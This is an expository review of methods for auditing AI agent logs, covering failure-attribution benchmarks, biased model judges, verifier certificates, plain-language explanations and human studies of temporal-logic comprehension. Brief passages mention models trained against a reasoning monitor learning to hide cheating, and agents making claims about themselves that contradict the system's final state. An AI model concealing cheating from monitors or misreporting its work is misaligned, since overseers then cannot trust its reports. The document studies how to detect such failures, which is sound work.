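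Luo and colleagues (November 2026) report the newest figures for identifying the decisive step. They also used LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected for *LongRCA Bench* (2026). These runs average 156 steps, and the decisive step typically comes 48 steps before the end.

| Test set | Reader | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best methods in 2025, Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
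| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5, whole log at once | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CoLFA | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA | GLM-5.3-Flash, whole log at once | 37.8% | 1.1% |
| LongRCA | GLM-5.3-Flash with CoLFA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

CoLFA, Luo and colleagues' method for selecting and condensing the log, starts from the final result and works backwards through the messages in which one agent handed work to another. The 2025 figures aren't strictly comparable with the later ones, because the earlier ones average over tests with and without the correct answer to the task, whereas Luo and colleagues always supplied it on Who&When. GLM-5.3-Flash is also a smaller model than Sonnet.

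Even so, accuracy drops as logs get longer. Given the whole log, Sonnet 5.5 found the exact step in 39.7% of cases in the part of Who&When where runs average about nine steps, but in only 2 of 58 cases in the part where they average about 52. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) attributes such failures partly to models' sensitivity to where information appears in a long text.

These tools are therefore useful for deciding where to start reading. On the long runs, the best method picked a step within five of the labelled one 36% of the time. A manager shouldn't discipline a supplier over a report that "the error occurred at step 31" unless someone has checked the claim.

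An incomplete log makes the task even harder. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model identified the right step in 30% of failed runs when it had the complete record, including what every agent had received, and in 17% when it had only the agents' outputs.

Scores on some test sets can also overstate accuracy. In the customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, agents mostly failed by giving up. No single action had made success impossible, so by convention the step where the agent gave up, usually near the end, was labeled as the decisive one. On the splits of this kind that they examined, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. When they replayed all 596 failures, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66, and on those the rule did little better than guessing.

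Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting how much a method outperforms the best rule that ignores the log's content. The methods they tested did no better than such a rule on runs where the agent gave up, although several published systems clearly outperformed such rules on other data. The last-step rule would do badly on LongRCA, where the decisive step usually comes much earlier.

### Biased judges and divided labellers

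Dubois and colleagues report that model judges can prefer longer answers and sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models. Judges comparing two transcripts may be influenced by which one comes first, and their numerical scores can bunch around a few values. The size of these biases varies between datasets, so the researchers advise measuring them on the logs in question. This would be particularly important for a shop whose agent and scanner use the same model.

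A judge may also accept the agent's claims about itself, such as "Ben's identity is confirmed" from the shop's agent, without looking for the identity check in the log. Sanayei and colleagues tested for this error by inserting faults in which the agent's claims contradicted the final state of the system. Sauron, a verifier that compares the log with the final state, had a detection rate 90 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. Gandalf, a rival verifier with access to both, flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones.

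The human labels are uncertain as well. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling Who&When and were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. Chen and colleagues found that agreement between their labellers was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both teams then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, so the published labels look more certain than the first readings were.

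The two teams also defined the decisive step differently. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 4 and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 6. Who&When labels step 4 as decisive because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues choose step 6 because the run could still have recovered until the checker failed. A model that learned one definition would get the other team's label wrong even if it understood the log.

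Unclear criteria in ordinary English cause the same difficulty as the badly written refund rule, even in simpler judgements. Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron's judgements with human labels on 2,586 criteria for an assistant's work and reviewed all 65 disagreements. In 48 of them, Sauron had applied the criterion more strictly than the people had, often failing the assistant over a single subclause. All but three of the disagreements were about the meaning of the criterion, not about the evidence. Clearer criteria could remove such disagreements, though a more capable model might not.

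Researchers can get more reliable labels by inserting errors themselves, because they then know exactly where each error is. Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. However, the mistakes agents make on their own may be different and harder to spot.

### The objection about judging the judge

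Kirgis and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal: evaluators who can't trust an agent may have no more reason to trust another model to read its log. Model judges may bring back the original problems, and someone would then need to evaluate the judges, and so on without end. Having strong models read million-token transcripts several times is also expensive.

They reply that reading is easier than acting, so a model that can't stay on task for thousands of steps may still be able to recognise one specific behaviour in a text it is given. They add that log analysis can be valuable without being perfect and costs less than running more evaluations.

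Their own test gives this some support. They looked for tasks in a 50-task customer-service benchmark where a flaw in the task, and not the agent, explained the failure. They flagged 25. A team at Amazon had examined the same tasks separately, and two models then applied a five-step rubric. With the researchers' own labels as the reference, the results were:

| Reader | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
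|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The models found nearly all the flawed tasks but also flagged many that the researchers considered sound. Some of those extra flags may be right. Sonnet flagged every task on the Amazon team's list, including four that Kirgis and colleagues had passed. Overall, Sonnet agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 40 of the 50 tasks, about as often as the Amazon team did, at 41.

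The reply is convincing for narrow, clearly defined questions, such as whether an agent refused. It is weaker for open questions such as "where did this go wrong?", because the reader has to follow the whole task and work out what the agent should have done. The low scores on long runs suggest that this kind of reading may not be much easier than doing the task.

In practice, an auditor can avoid an endless regress of models checking models by comparing the judge with people on a sample and publishing the error rate. Adding a second model works less well, because two models can agree for the same bad reason. GPT-5 and Sonnet both flagged at least six tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound.

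Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $3 per assistant run, checking each against an average of 26 criteria. Checking 10,000 runs would cost about $30,000, which is a lot for routine monitoring but far less than paying people to read them all. An auditor could use a cheap scanner on every run and the expensive one only on the runs that the cheap one flags.

### What a labelled set can't show

A scanner's score applies to logs that resemble the ones people labelled, and small differences can matter. Naagarajan and Streif tested a simple detector that measures how much a run's text differs from the text of successful runs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer but 0.547, close to guessing, when another model did. A language model that reads the text may be less affected, but a shop that validated its scanner on simulated customers would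 need to label some conversations with real customers to find out.

A labelled set also covers only the behaviour that someone thought to label. The refusal scanner could keep its F1 of 0.998 and still miss an agent that paid every refund twice. This is one reason to keep reading some transcripts by hand, with no particular question in mind, even after a scanner has passed its tests.

Agents may also change in response to the scanner. Sanayei and colleagues cite research in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide evidence of cheating. If a developer uses a scanner's verdicts to train an agent, the scanner's accuracy measured on transcripts from before the training may no longer hold.

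A method can match an expert's label without helping to fix the agent. The direct test would be to correct the step the method names, rerun the agent from there and see whether it succeeds. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet done this for CoLFA. Chen and colleagues did use reruns to check candidate steps, which raised the share of correctly named steps from 30.3% to 33.3%, but they still judged correctness by the experts' labels.

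## Turning certificates and counterexamples into plain language

A sound monitor or model checker gives the correct result for the rule and data it receives, whereas a language model can misread a log. But the result may be a formula or a list of states that someone has to put into words or pictures before a compliance officer can act on it. An explanation can be easy to read and still misstate the certificate. Researchers have measured how often this happens, though mostly without consulting readers.

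### What a verifier can return

Readers can misunderstand each kind of output in a different way:

| Output | What it establishes | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on a log | The recorded events obey the rule | The system will also obey it next week |
| Counterexample from a model | At least one possible sequence of events breaks the rule | This has already happened to a customer |
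| Inductive invariant | No run of the modelled system, however long, breaks the rule | The states in the list are events that took place |
| Failed invariant | This attempt at a proof did not work | The system breaks the rule |
| Bounded result | No violation within a fixed number of steps | The system is safe |
| Timeout | The solver ran out of time | The rule is probably broken, or probably fine |

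"No violation found within the bound" is probably the easiest result to misread. Suppose a shop's software skips the identity check on the tenth refund in a conversation. A search that covers only the first eight refunds will correctly report no violation, even though the software isn't safe.

Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, encountered this problem in chip designs. They inserted faults and counted how many the formal checks caught. The checks caught at least 90% of the faults in six of the seven designs, but only 36.8% in the seventh, a memory controller. They explain that some timing faults had no visible effect within the number of steps the solver explored.

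Inserting faults can also expose a rule that passes for a trivial reason, as a refund rule does on a day without refunds. The shop could copy its log and move Ana's 09:00 check to 09:15, after her first refund. The 30-minute rule would then report that refund, but the badly written refund rule would still pass, which should prompt someone to recheck that rule.

A timeout mainly reflects which solver was used and how long it was allowed to run. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that the solver Z3 timed out on three of nine verification tasks, while another solver, Yices, finished all nine.

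Even a "yes" verdict can mislead readers. In Rodriguez and colleagues' sample explanations, "Verdict: YES" introduces both a successful safety proof and a search that found an 11-step violation. In another sample, the reason given that a property "does not hold" is that one step leads out of a candidate invariant. That reason is sufficient only if the system can reach the state where the step begins and the step ends in an unsafe state. Otherwise, the step shows only that the candidate was a poor choice.

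### Templates, diagrams and highlighted traces

The simplest way to explain a result is with a template, a fixed sentence with gaps that a program fills in from the certificate. For Ana's second refund, the template might be "The last identity check of [customer] was [number] minutes before the refund; the limit is [number]." If the template is right, every sentence it produces is faithful to the certificate. But this one doesn't work for Ben, who had no earlier check, so someone has to write another template for his case.

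A diagram can show order and timing without a formula:

```
09:00     09:10     09:20                   09:50
check     refund    |--- no check of Ana ---|
                    window opens            refund
```

Drawing the sequence of events works well for a short counterexample. A diagram of a long trace soon becomes crowded, and a proof that no violation exists has no such sequence to draw.

Highlighting the entries that caused the violation can make a crowded trace easier to read. A trace typically gives a value for every signal, including many that are irrelevant to the failure, so *CIll (2026)*, a system that helps language models find invariants, first shortens each trace. *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (2019) describes an earlier tool that marks causes as red dots along the trace. The proof trees that some monitors produce also select the relevant entries, but readers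 have to follow the structure of the formula.

There is more than one way to define a cause. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, distinguish two kinds of explanation for a violation:

- A **sufficient reason** is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the violation, whatever else in the trace changes.
- A **minimal change** is a set of facts whose reversal removes the violation, with no unnecessary reversals.

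In the refund log, one sufficient reason for the violation is that the shop refunded Ana at 09:50 and neither of the two entries in the 30-minute window, at 09:30 and 09:50, records a check of her. Another is that the shop refunded Ben at 09:12 and none of the three entries in his window, at 09:00, 09:10 and 09:12, records a check of him. To make the log comply without adding entries, someone would have to reverse one of the three facts about Ana and one of the four about Ben, so this five-line log has 3 × 4 = 12 minimal changes.

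A "minimal" change also isn't necessarily the smallest. Fionda and colleagues use the example of a delivery robot that must eventually serve every request and must charge immediately after a low-battery signal. In a trace with two moments, requests arrive at both, the robot makes no delivery, and the battery is low at the second. One minimal change takes three edits, adding a delivery at the first moment and removing both the request and the low-battery signal at the second. Adding a delivery at the second moment and removing the low-battery signal would also work and takes only two edits.

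On real logs the numbers are much larger. Fionda and colleagues tested 3,422 traces from six event logs, including one about sepsis patients, and allowed ten seconds of computing time per trace. The program listed every explanation for about 31% of the traces. Among those, the typical trace had between 12 and 177 sufficient reasons, depending on the log. The median reason contained four to six facts, and the median minimal change contained 12 to 20.

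A tool that highlights one cause often leaves out dozens of others, and which cause it highlights may affect whom the reader blames. "The shop refunded Ana" directs attention to the agent that paid, while "nobody checked Ana" directs it to the identity service. A fair display would show that other explanations exist.

### Prose from a language model

A language model can write about any trace without a template, but it can make mistakes that a template can't. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explain eight counterexamples from chip designs. The researchers had already written down the correct answers, and they counted an explanation as faithful only if it named the right moment, signal and kind of failure and made no unsupported claims about signals.

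With the original prompt, three of the eight explanations were faithful. Every explanation included the right signal, and none included an invented one. The unfaithful ones usually gave the time when signals first diverged instead of the time when the rule failed, or gave a vague cause such as "timing error". A revised prompt produced faithful explanations in all six cases the researchers tried it on. The explanations for the other two cases were faithful after the researchers added hints specific to each case.

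The revised prompt included the step at which the rule failed, so the model could name the right moment without reading the trace. This is good engineering, since the verifier already identifies that step. But it means the improvement isn't evidence that the model got better at reading traces. Eight cases are also too few to estimate an error rate.

### Rebuilding the certificate from its explanation

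Rodriguez and colleagues test faithfulness without needing a person who knows the right answer. If an explanation is faithful, someone who sees only the explanation should be able to rebuild the certificate, or part of it, without adding anything false. In their system, one neural network writes the explanation, and a second tries to rebuild the certificate from that text alone. An ordinary program then splits the original and rebuilt certificates into facts, such as which state comes third on a path, and compares the two sets.

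Writing C for the original certificate, C′ for the rebuilt one and F for the set of facts in each, the two scores are:

```
soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|
coverage  = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|
```

Soundness is the share of rebuilt facts that appear in the original, and coverage is the share of original facts that appear in the rebuilt version. An explanation counts as sound only if its soundness is 1, so a single wrong fact makes it unsound.

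Suppose the certificate for Ana's second refund contains four facts: the customer is Ana, the refund was at 09:50, her last check was 50 minutes earlier, and the limit is 30 minutes.

| Explanation | Rebuilt facts | Soundness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana was never checked." | Customer Ana; no earlier check | 1/2, fails | 1/4 |
| "Ana's last check was 50 minutes earlier; the limit is 30." | Customer Ana; 50 minutes; limit 30 | 3/3, passes | 3/4 |
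| "There was a problem with Ana's refund." | Customer Ana | 1/1, passes | 1/4 |

The last explanation passes but is nearly useless, so coverage matters too. Rodriguez and colleagues don't demand full coverage, because listing every state on a long path can make an explanation harder to read. For an inductive invariant, however, they want high coverage, because leaving out one state can break the argument.

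The networks' training set had 5,841 certificates from financial compliance workflows, with explanations produced from 48 templates. The workflows have 207 named states, such as "SanctionsScreening". The explaining network can copy these names from the certificate, so it doesn't have to spell them out. The test set had 420 certificates of six kinds, half with the verdict "yes" and half "no".

The comparison covered four language models in all 16 pairings, with one model explaining and one rebuilding. The trained system produced sound explanations for 90.0% of the certificates, compared with 76.1% for the best pair, which used Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles. None of the four is among today's strongest models, so the gap may now be smaller.

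The test is so strict that one language model's explanation failed over a capital letter. The certificate contained the state "CounterpartyExposure", and the explanation called it "CounterPartyExposure". The comparison program treats this as an invented state, so soundness fell to 4/5. The mistake would matter if another program had to look up the name, but a compliance officer would probably not notice it. Some of the language models' other failures may be equally harmless.

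The same test penalizes omissions only lightly. One sample explanation states that a property "is safe up to depth 11". If the explanation left out "up to depth 11", the second network would rebuild fewer facts, but they could all be correct, so coverage would fall slightly and soundness could still be 1. The test can therefore pass an explanation that presents a bounded result as a general guarantee of safety, even though it can fail one over a capital letter.

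The 90.0% also depends on choosing among 37 settings. With its best single setting, the trained system scored only 61.7%, below the best language-model pair. For some kinds of certificate, Rodriguez and colleagues fixed the choice in advance. For the others, they ran all 37 settings and kept the explanation with the highest coverage. They did not run a similar search with the language models. They estimate that 37 language-model calls would take about six minutes and cost $0.74 per certificate, which is impractical for a bank with thousands of certificates a day but affordable for an auditor with twenty.

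Plain templates may do even better. When the second network was given the original template explanations, it rebuilt 96.4% of the certificates without a wrong fact, so for these twelve categories the templates outscored the network trained on them. Rodriguez and colleagues object that every new domain needs new templates, but their network would need retraining too. The network might be worth using where certificates vary too much for templates, though the researchers haven't tested it on such certificates.

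Two networks that train together might also develop a private code. To test for this, Rodriguez and colleagues shuffled the words of each explanation before passing it to the second network. The share of sound results fell from 61.7% to 6.2%, so the network depends on word order. It could still guess correctly from an ambiguous sentence that would confuse a person. The workflow owners told the researchers that the explanations were comprehensible, but no one has formally tested them with readers.

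Rebuilding a certificate also cannot show that the rule was right. The explanation "All three refunds pass because each customer has an identity check in the log" would accurately tell the compliance officer why the refunds passed the badly written refund rule, even though that rule checks the wrong thing.

### Translating the rule back into English

A similar round trip can help to check the rule itself. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) have one language model translate a specification into English without access to the original requirement, and another compare the translation with the requirement. They withhold the requirement because it could bias the translation. A model told that the program should sort a list may describe the specification as requiring sorting when it doesn't fully do so. In their example, the specification requires only that the output be in increasing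 order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Amster and colleagues tested *claimcheck* on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages, including Lean. The average of its accuracy on matching pairs and its accuracy on mismatched pairs was between 88% and 93%, depending on the language, compared with 83% to 89% for a single model that saw both texts and had the same guidance. The advantage nearly disappeared with a stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which did about as well in one step. They also cite an earlier comparison on Lean statements in which the round trip did clearly worse than a direct judge.

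A successful round trip can preserve a mistake. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translated 64 requirements into formulas, back into English, and into formulas again, and all 64 final formulas were equivalent to the first ones. But if a first formula had misstated its requirement, the later translations could have reproduced the error exactly. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that a round trip is not always a reliable sign of a correct translation.

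The shop's problem would be hard to catch this way. The handbook's instruction, "refunded customers must be identity-checked", was ambiguous, so the badly written rule translates back into almost the same words.

### Comparing rules by the cases they decide differently

When a requirement is ambiguous, it may be easier to ask people about a case than about a formula. Vernie and Grabmair (2026) do this for legislation in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*. They find situations where two formal versions of the same provision give different results, and turn some of these into short stories for a lawyer.

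Their worked example is an invented rule about personal data. An organisation may keep the data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It must delete them if "(a) the retention period has expired; (b) the person has requested erasure". The text doesn't specify whether one condition is enough or both are necessary. With *b* for a legal basis, *p* for an expired period and *e* for an erasure request, the two readings of "may keep the data" are:

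```
A = b AND NOT (p OR e)      either condition requires deletion
B = b AND NOT (p AND e)     only both together require deletion
```

Without a legal basis, neither version allows the organisation to keep the data, so they agree. With one, the answers are:

| Period expired | Erasure requested | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Keep | Keep |
| Yes | No | Delete | Keep |
| No | Yes | Delete | Keep |
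| Yes | Yes | Delete | Delete |

The solver looks for *prime implicants* of the disagreement. A prime implicant is a set of conditions that guarantees the two versions give different answers, but would no longer guarantee it if any condition were removed. The two prime implicants here are "legal basis, period expired, no request" and "legal basis, period not expired, request". If we dropped "no request" from the first, the person might have asked for erasure, and then both versions would require deletion. A condition that doesn't affect the disagreement, such as the person's age, would never appear in a prime implicant, so a lawyer wouldn't have to read a separate case for each age.

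A language model then turns the conditions into a scenario that a lawyer can assess without seeing either formula. For example, a hospital holds a patient's treatment records on a statutory basis. The retention period ended last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. May the hospital keep the records?

Vernie and Grabmair had nine language models each formalise ten EU provisions, which gave 360 pairs of formalisations. The models split up the law differently, so Claude Opus 4.6 first matched conditions that meant the same thing. The researchers excluded 56 pairs that had too little in common. About half of the remaining 304 pairs agreed in every case the solver could compare. Pairs whose conditions matched more closely didn't have noticeably fewer disagreements, so a reviewer can't assume that two formalisations agree because they look alike. One pair had 58,283 prime implicants.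 The researchers grouped disagreements with the same origin and turned 148 representative cases into scenarios.

One scenario concerned Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer people's race. It exempts "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the scenario, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from facial geometry and isn't used to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets.

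Of the nine formalisations, four prohibited the system, four allowed it and one did neither. Those from Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibited it because they limited the law enforcement exception to lawfully acquired data. Those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 allowed it because they treated law enforcement as enough for an exception. Vernie and Grabmair found a similar divide between the European Commission's guidelines and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and they take no position on who is right. The even split is useful because it directs a lawyer to an unsettled question, but counting models is not a sound way to settle it.

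*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) uses short traces to choose among several candidate formulas. The method would work well for the shop. Comparing the two refund rules would produce Ben's case, in which he received 60 at 09:12 and passed an identity check at 09:30. A manager who has never seen temporal logic can say whether the refund was allowed, and her answer rules out one of the formulas. If each answer eliminates half the remaining candidates, four answers are enough to choose among 16. The paper reports 1.57 times the translation accuracy of earlier methods and up to 10.83 times less manual checking.

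Comparing cases can't reveal a mistake that every version shares. In a scenario about a gym contract, the comparison exposed an error in Kimi's formalisation, which required two conditions where either should have been enough. But Kimi's and GLM-5.1's formalisations both got a different part of the same provision wrong in the same way, so the comparison didn't expose that error.

The scenarios may also not match the solver's conditions, because a language model writes them and Vernie and Grabmair didn't check them. If the hospital story had implied that the patient wanted the records deleted, a lawyer's answer would be about a different case. The researchers also haven't tested whether lawyers understand the scenarios as intended, or whether reading them helps lawyers choose a better formalisation.

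## Experiments on whether people understand specifications and verdicts

A scenario, formula or counterexample is useful only if its readers, such as lawyers, understand it as the writer intended. Researchers who propose such outputs seldom check whether readers do. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, none of which had tested this on anyone except its own authors. Existing experiments suggest that people are fairly good at judging a single case and much worse at judging a rule.

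### Judging rules in a game

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults from a pool of public volunteers and from formal-methods research groups. The participants learned a simple grid game in which a blue agent has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents that never move. Each participant then judged 30 of 60 cases. Each case showed a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, which is related to the logic behind the refund rule but can also compare measured quantities such as a robot's position. The participant had to decide whether *every* plan that obeyed the specification would win.

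A simplified specification of this kind, for an agent that starts at home, might be:

```
EVENTUALLY[0,20] at_flag
AND EVENTUALLY[0,30] at_home
AND ALWAYS[0,30] NOT near_red
```

The agent can satisfy this specification without winning, even though the specification looks right. It requires the agent to reach the flag within 20 steps, be at home within 30, and stay away from the red agents throughout. But the agent is already at home at step 0, which satisfies the second line, so it could walk to the flag and stop there. The badly written refund rule has the same fault, since it also requires an event without requiring that it happen at the right time.

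Participants chose whether a specification was valid, invalid because no plan can satisfy it, or invalid because some plans that satisfy it lose. Their accuracy averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would average 33%, but half of the 60 cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would average 50%.

The participants leaned towards answering "valid", which Siu and colleagues call an affirmation bias. They were right much more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong much more often than right about specifications that allowed a loss. The researchers suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Wrongly answering "valid" is the more dangerous error for an auditor, because it means approving a faulty rule.

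Each specification appeared as the raw formula, indented English text, or a decision tree. The format made no significant difference to accuracy. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, although all the specifications were short compared with what a real robot would need.

Experience with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident, about as much when they were wrong as when they were right. A manager therefore can't treat a specialist's confidence as evidence that a rule is correct, at least when the specialist has checked it only by eye. The group was small, though, and specialists don't usually check specifications this way.

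### Making people show their work

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results with a teaching method in a follow-up also titled *STL*. They recruited 55 adults for a similar game. Each participant judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%.

A control group answered without drawing anything, while the other participants first had to draw paths for the agent. They needed three paths that obeyed the specification and led to a win before they could answer "valid", or one that obeyed it and led to a loss before they could answer "invalid". For some of these participants, a monitor checked each path and rejected any that broke the specification. The rest got no feedback.

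| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. After the researchers removed people who had given up, each group had only about 15 members, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of five or ten points. Even so, accuracy improved very little for nearly twice the time.

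The paths that participants drew suggest why. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification, so some participants had misunderstood it. But when a specification was faulty, those who wrongly approved it were *more* likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to find three winning paths, but this doesn't show that no losing path exists. One participant instead searched for a counterexample, as the question requires, by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for counterexamples, and testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for them as part of their jobs.

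The follow-up did not reproduce the affirmation bias, since accuracy was about the same for valid and invalid specifications. Other evidence for the bias is mixed in quality. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. In one small group of students, right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones when the sequence satisfied the formula, but not when it violated the formula. Siu and colleagues also cite work from the 1990s that found a similar bias among people trained in Z, an older specification language. The bias may be real but depend on the task. The follow-up may have weakened it by requiring people to produce a losing path, or by giving them only one way to say "invalid".

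Adding reviewers may not help much. If three people are each right 65% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 72% of the time. Errors are unlikely to be independent, because some rules mislead nearly everyone. On the hardest specification in the follow-up, only 32% of answers were correct. A majority vote of three such readers would be right about 24% of the time, less often than one reader alone.

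### A missing "always"

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied what people get wrong about linear temporal logic, in four rounds over two years. Two of the researchers had attended a talk where the speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither he nor the audience noticed, though the audience knew something about the subject. The researchers first had 90 students write questions for one another, which brought out confusions that an expert might not think to test. They then gave the most productive questions to 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud.

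The commonest mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". The shop's rule shows why it matters:

```
ALWAYS (refund(c) IMPLIES ONCE[0,1800] check(c))
        refund(c) IMPLIES ONCE[0,1800] check(c)
```

In linear temporal logic, a formula without "always" or another temporal operator in front applies only to the first moment. The first entry in the shop's log is Ana's identity check at 09:00, not a refund, so the "if" part of the second formula is false and the whole formula is true. The log passes, and it would still pass if the shop added any number of unchecked refunds after 09:00. Some monitors, including MonPoly, test a formula at every entry whether or not it begins with "always", so the same formula can check the whole log in one tool and only the first entry in another.

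Readers also make the matching mistake of assuming an "always" that isn't in the formula. In one survey question, the formula meant roughly "if the red light is on now, it will be on three steps from now", but four researchers and 12 students took it to mean "*whenever* the red light is on". If the writer left out "always" by mistake, a reviewer who misreads the formula this way will approve it without noticing the error, so a second reader is no protection in that case.

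"Until" also causes trouble, because the logical operator is stricter than the English word. Suppose a rule says that the shop makes no refund to Ben until he passes an identity check:

`(NOT refund(Ben)) UNTIL check(Ben)`

If Ben never asks for a refund and never has a check, the formula is false, because "until" in this logic also requires the check to happen eventually. Most people would say that the shop has obeyed the rule. Half of the 57 students, nine of the 11 later ones and two researchers missed the requirement that the check must happen.

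Some people read the "until" operator as stricter than it is. They thought "the motor is on until the robot arrives" requires the motor to stop when the robot arrives, but the formula allows it to keep running. This mistake probably comes from ordinary English, in which the sentence does suggest that the motor stops.

Students got 23% of the questions wrong when they had to translate a formula into English and 47% when they had to write a formula. The researchers who took part got 15% and 28% wrong. Some of these errors may be slips or may result from faults in the English questions, which were reworded between rounds. But the interviews give evidence that most of the main misconceptions are real, because participants explained what they thought the operators meant.

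### Logs that end

Standard linear temporal logic describes infinite sequences, but an audited log ends. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues also tested people's understanding of the version for finite sequences. In this version, "At every entry, the light is on at the next entry" can never be true of a log, because the last entry has no next one.

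They collected over 3,000 answers. The percentages of wrong answers for three types of question were:

| Group | Does this sequence satisfy the formula? | Put the formula into English | Write the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Computer science students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a specialist symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students, after reading a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
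| Embedded-systems students, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The first three groups answered questions about the finite version, and the last two about the standard one. The groups also got different selections of questions, and the second test for the embedded-systems students was harder than the first, so small differences between rows mean little.

The order of difficulty is the same in every row. People made the fewest mistakes when they judged one sequence and the most when they wrote a formula. This supports asking a manager about Ben's refund instead of showing her the rule.

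The researchers at the symposium did slightly worse than the computer science students, even though the event was about this logic. They had 15 minutes and no introduction to the finite version, whereas the students had just had lectures on it. Only 11 of the 24 researchers said they knew the finite version well. The comparison isn't fair, but a company that relies on one specialist who learned temporal logic years ago should probably allow for the specialist having forgotten some of it.

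Practice might help, and *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor that identifies which misconception best explains a person's mistakes and sets more questions on it. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. A missing or assumed "always" was again the most common problem, matching 29% of the wrong answers. These figures come from ordinary use without a comparison group, so they show what people find hard but not how much the tutor teaches them.

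### Small counterexamples can mislead

Someone who can't read the formula can still look at examples. A program called a model finder can generate situations that a specification allows, or counterexamples to a claim about it. There may be millions, so the designer has to decide which to show. The smallest seem an obvious choice because they contain no irrelevant detail.

In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 60 students in a logic course. The students had modelled a way of clearing unused items from a computer's memory. The method fails when items refer to one another in a loop, because each item then seems to be in use. The students had to add a condition that ruled out loops of any length. One group saw only the smallest counterexamples and another saw only the largest.

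Of the 35 students who saw small counterexamples, 28 switched back to the tool's normal output, as did 10 of the 25 who saw large ones. Of the seven who stayed with small counterexamples, three found the right condition. Three others ruled out only items that refer to themselves, which excluded the smallest counterexample but did not fix the underlying fault.

Students did no better with large counterexamples. Only two of the 15 who kept using them found the right condition, and five again ruled out only self-reference. The pictures contained longer loops, but an arrow from an item to itself was easier to see. So many students dropped out that the study can't show which kind of counterexample is better, but it shows that a mathematically neat choice can be hard to use.

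The same mistake could happen in the shop. If the report's only counterexample is Ben's refund, which had no earlier check, an engineer might make the software confirm only that the customer has an earlier check. Ana's last refund would still go through, even though it came 50 minutes after her check.

In a second exercise, students had to repair a specification that wrongly kept a cat called Kitty Bacon out of his own club. One group saw highlighting on all the parts of the specification that together made his membership impossible. The other saw a narrower explanation, limited to the parts responsible in one particular example. In the first group, 22 of 28 students chose the right repair, compared with 23 of 35 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But six students in the second group, and none in the first, chose a repair that broke another part of the specification.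 Danas and colleagues suspect that the extra highlighting made students think about the rest of the specification before changing it.

*User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* (Danas, 2016), an earlier thesis by one of the same researchers, found in tests with online workers that the smallest counterexamples helped in some cases and did harm in others. Some people preferred seeing only what was necessary, while others felt more confident with a larger example.

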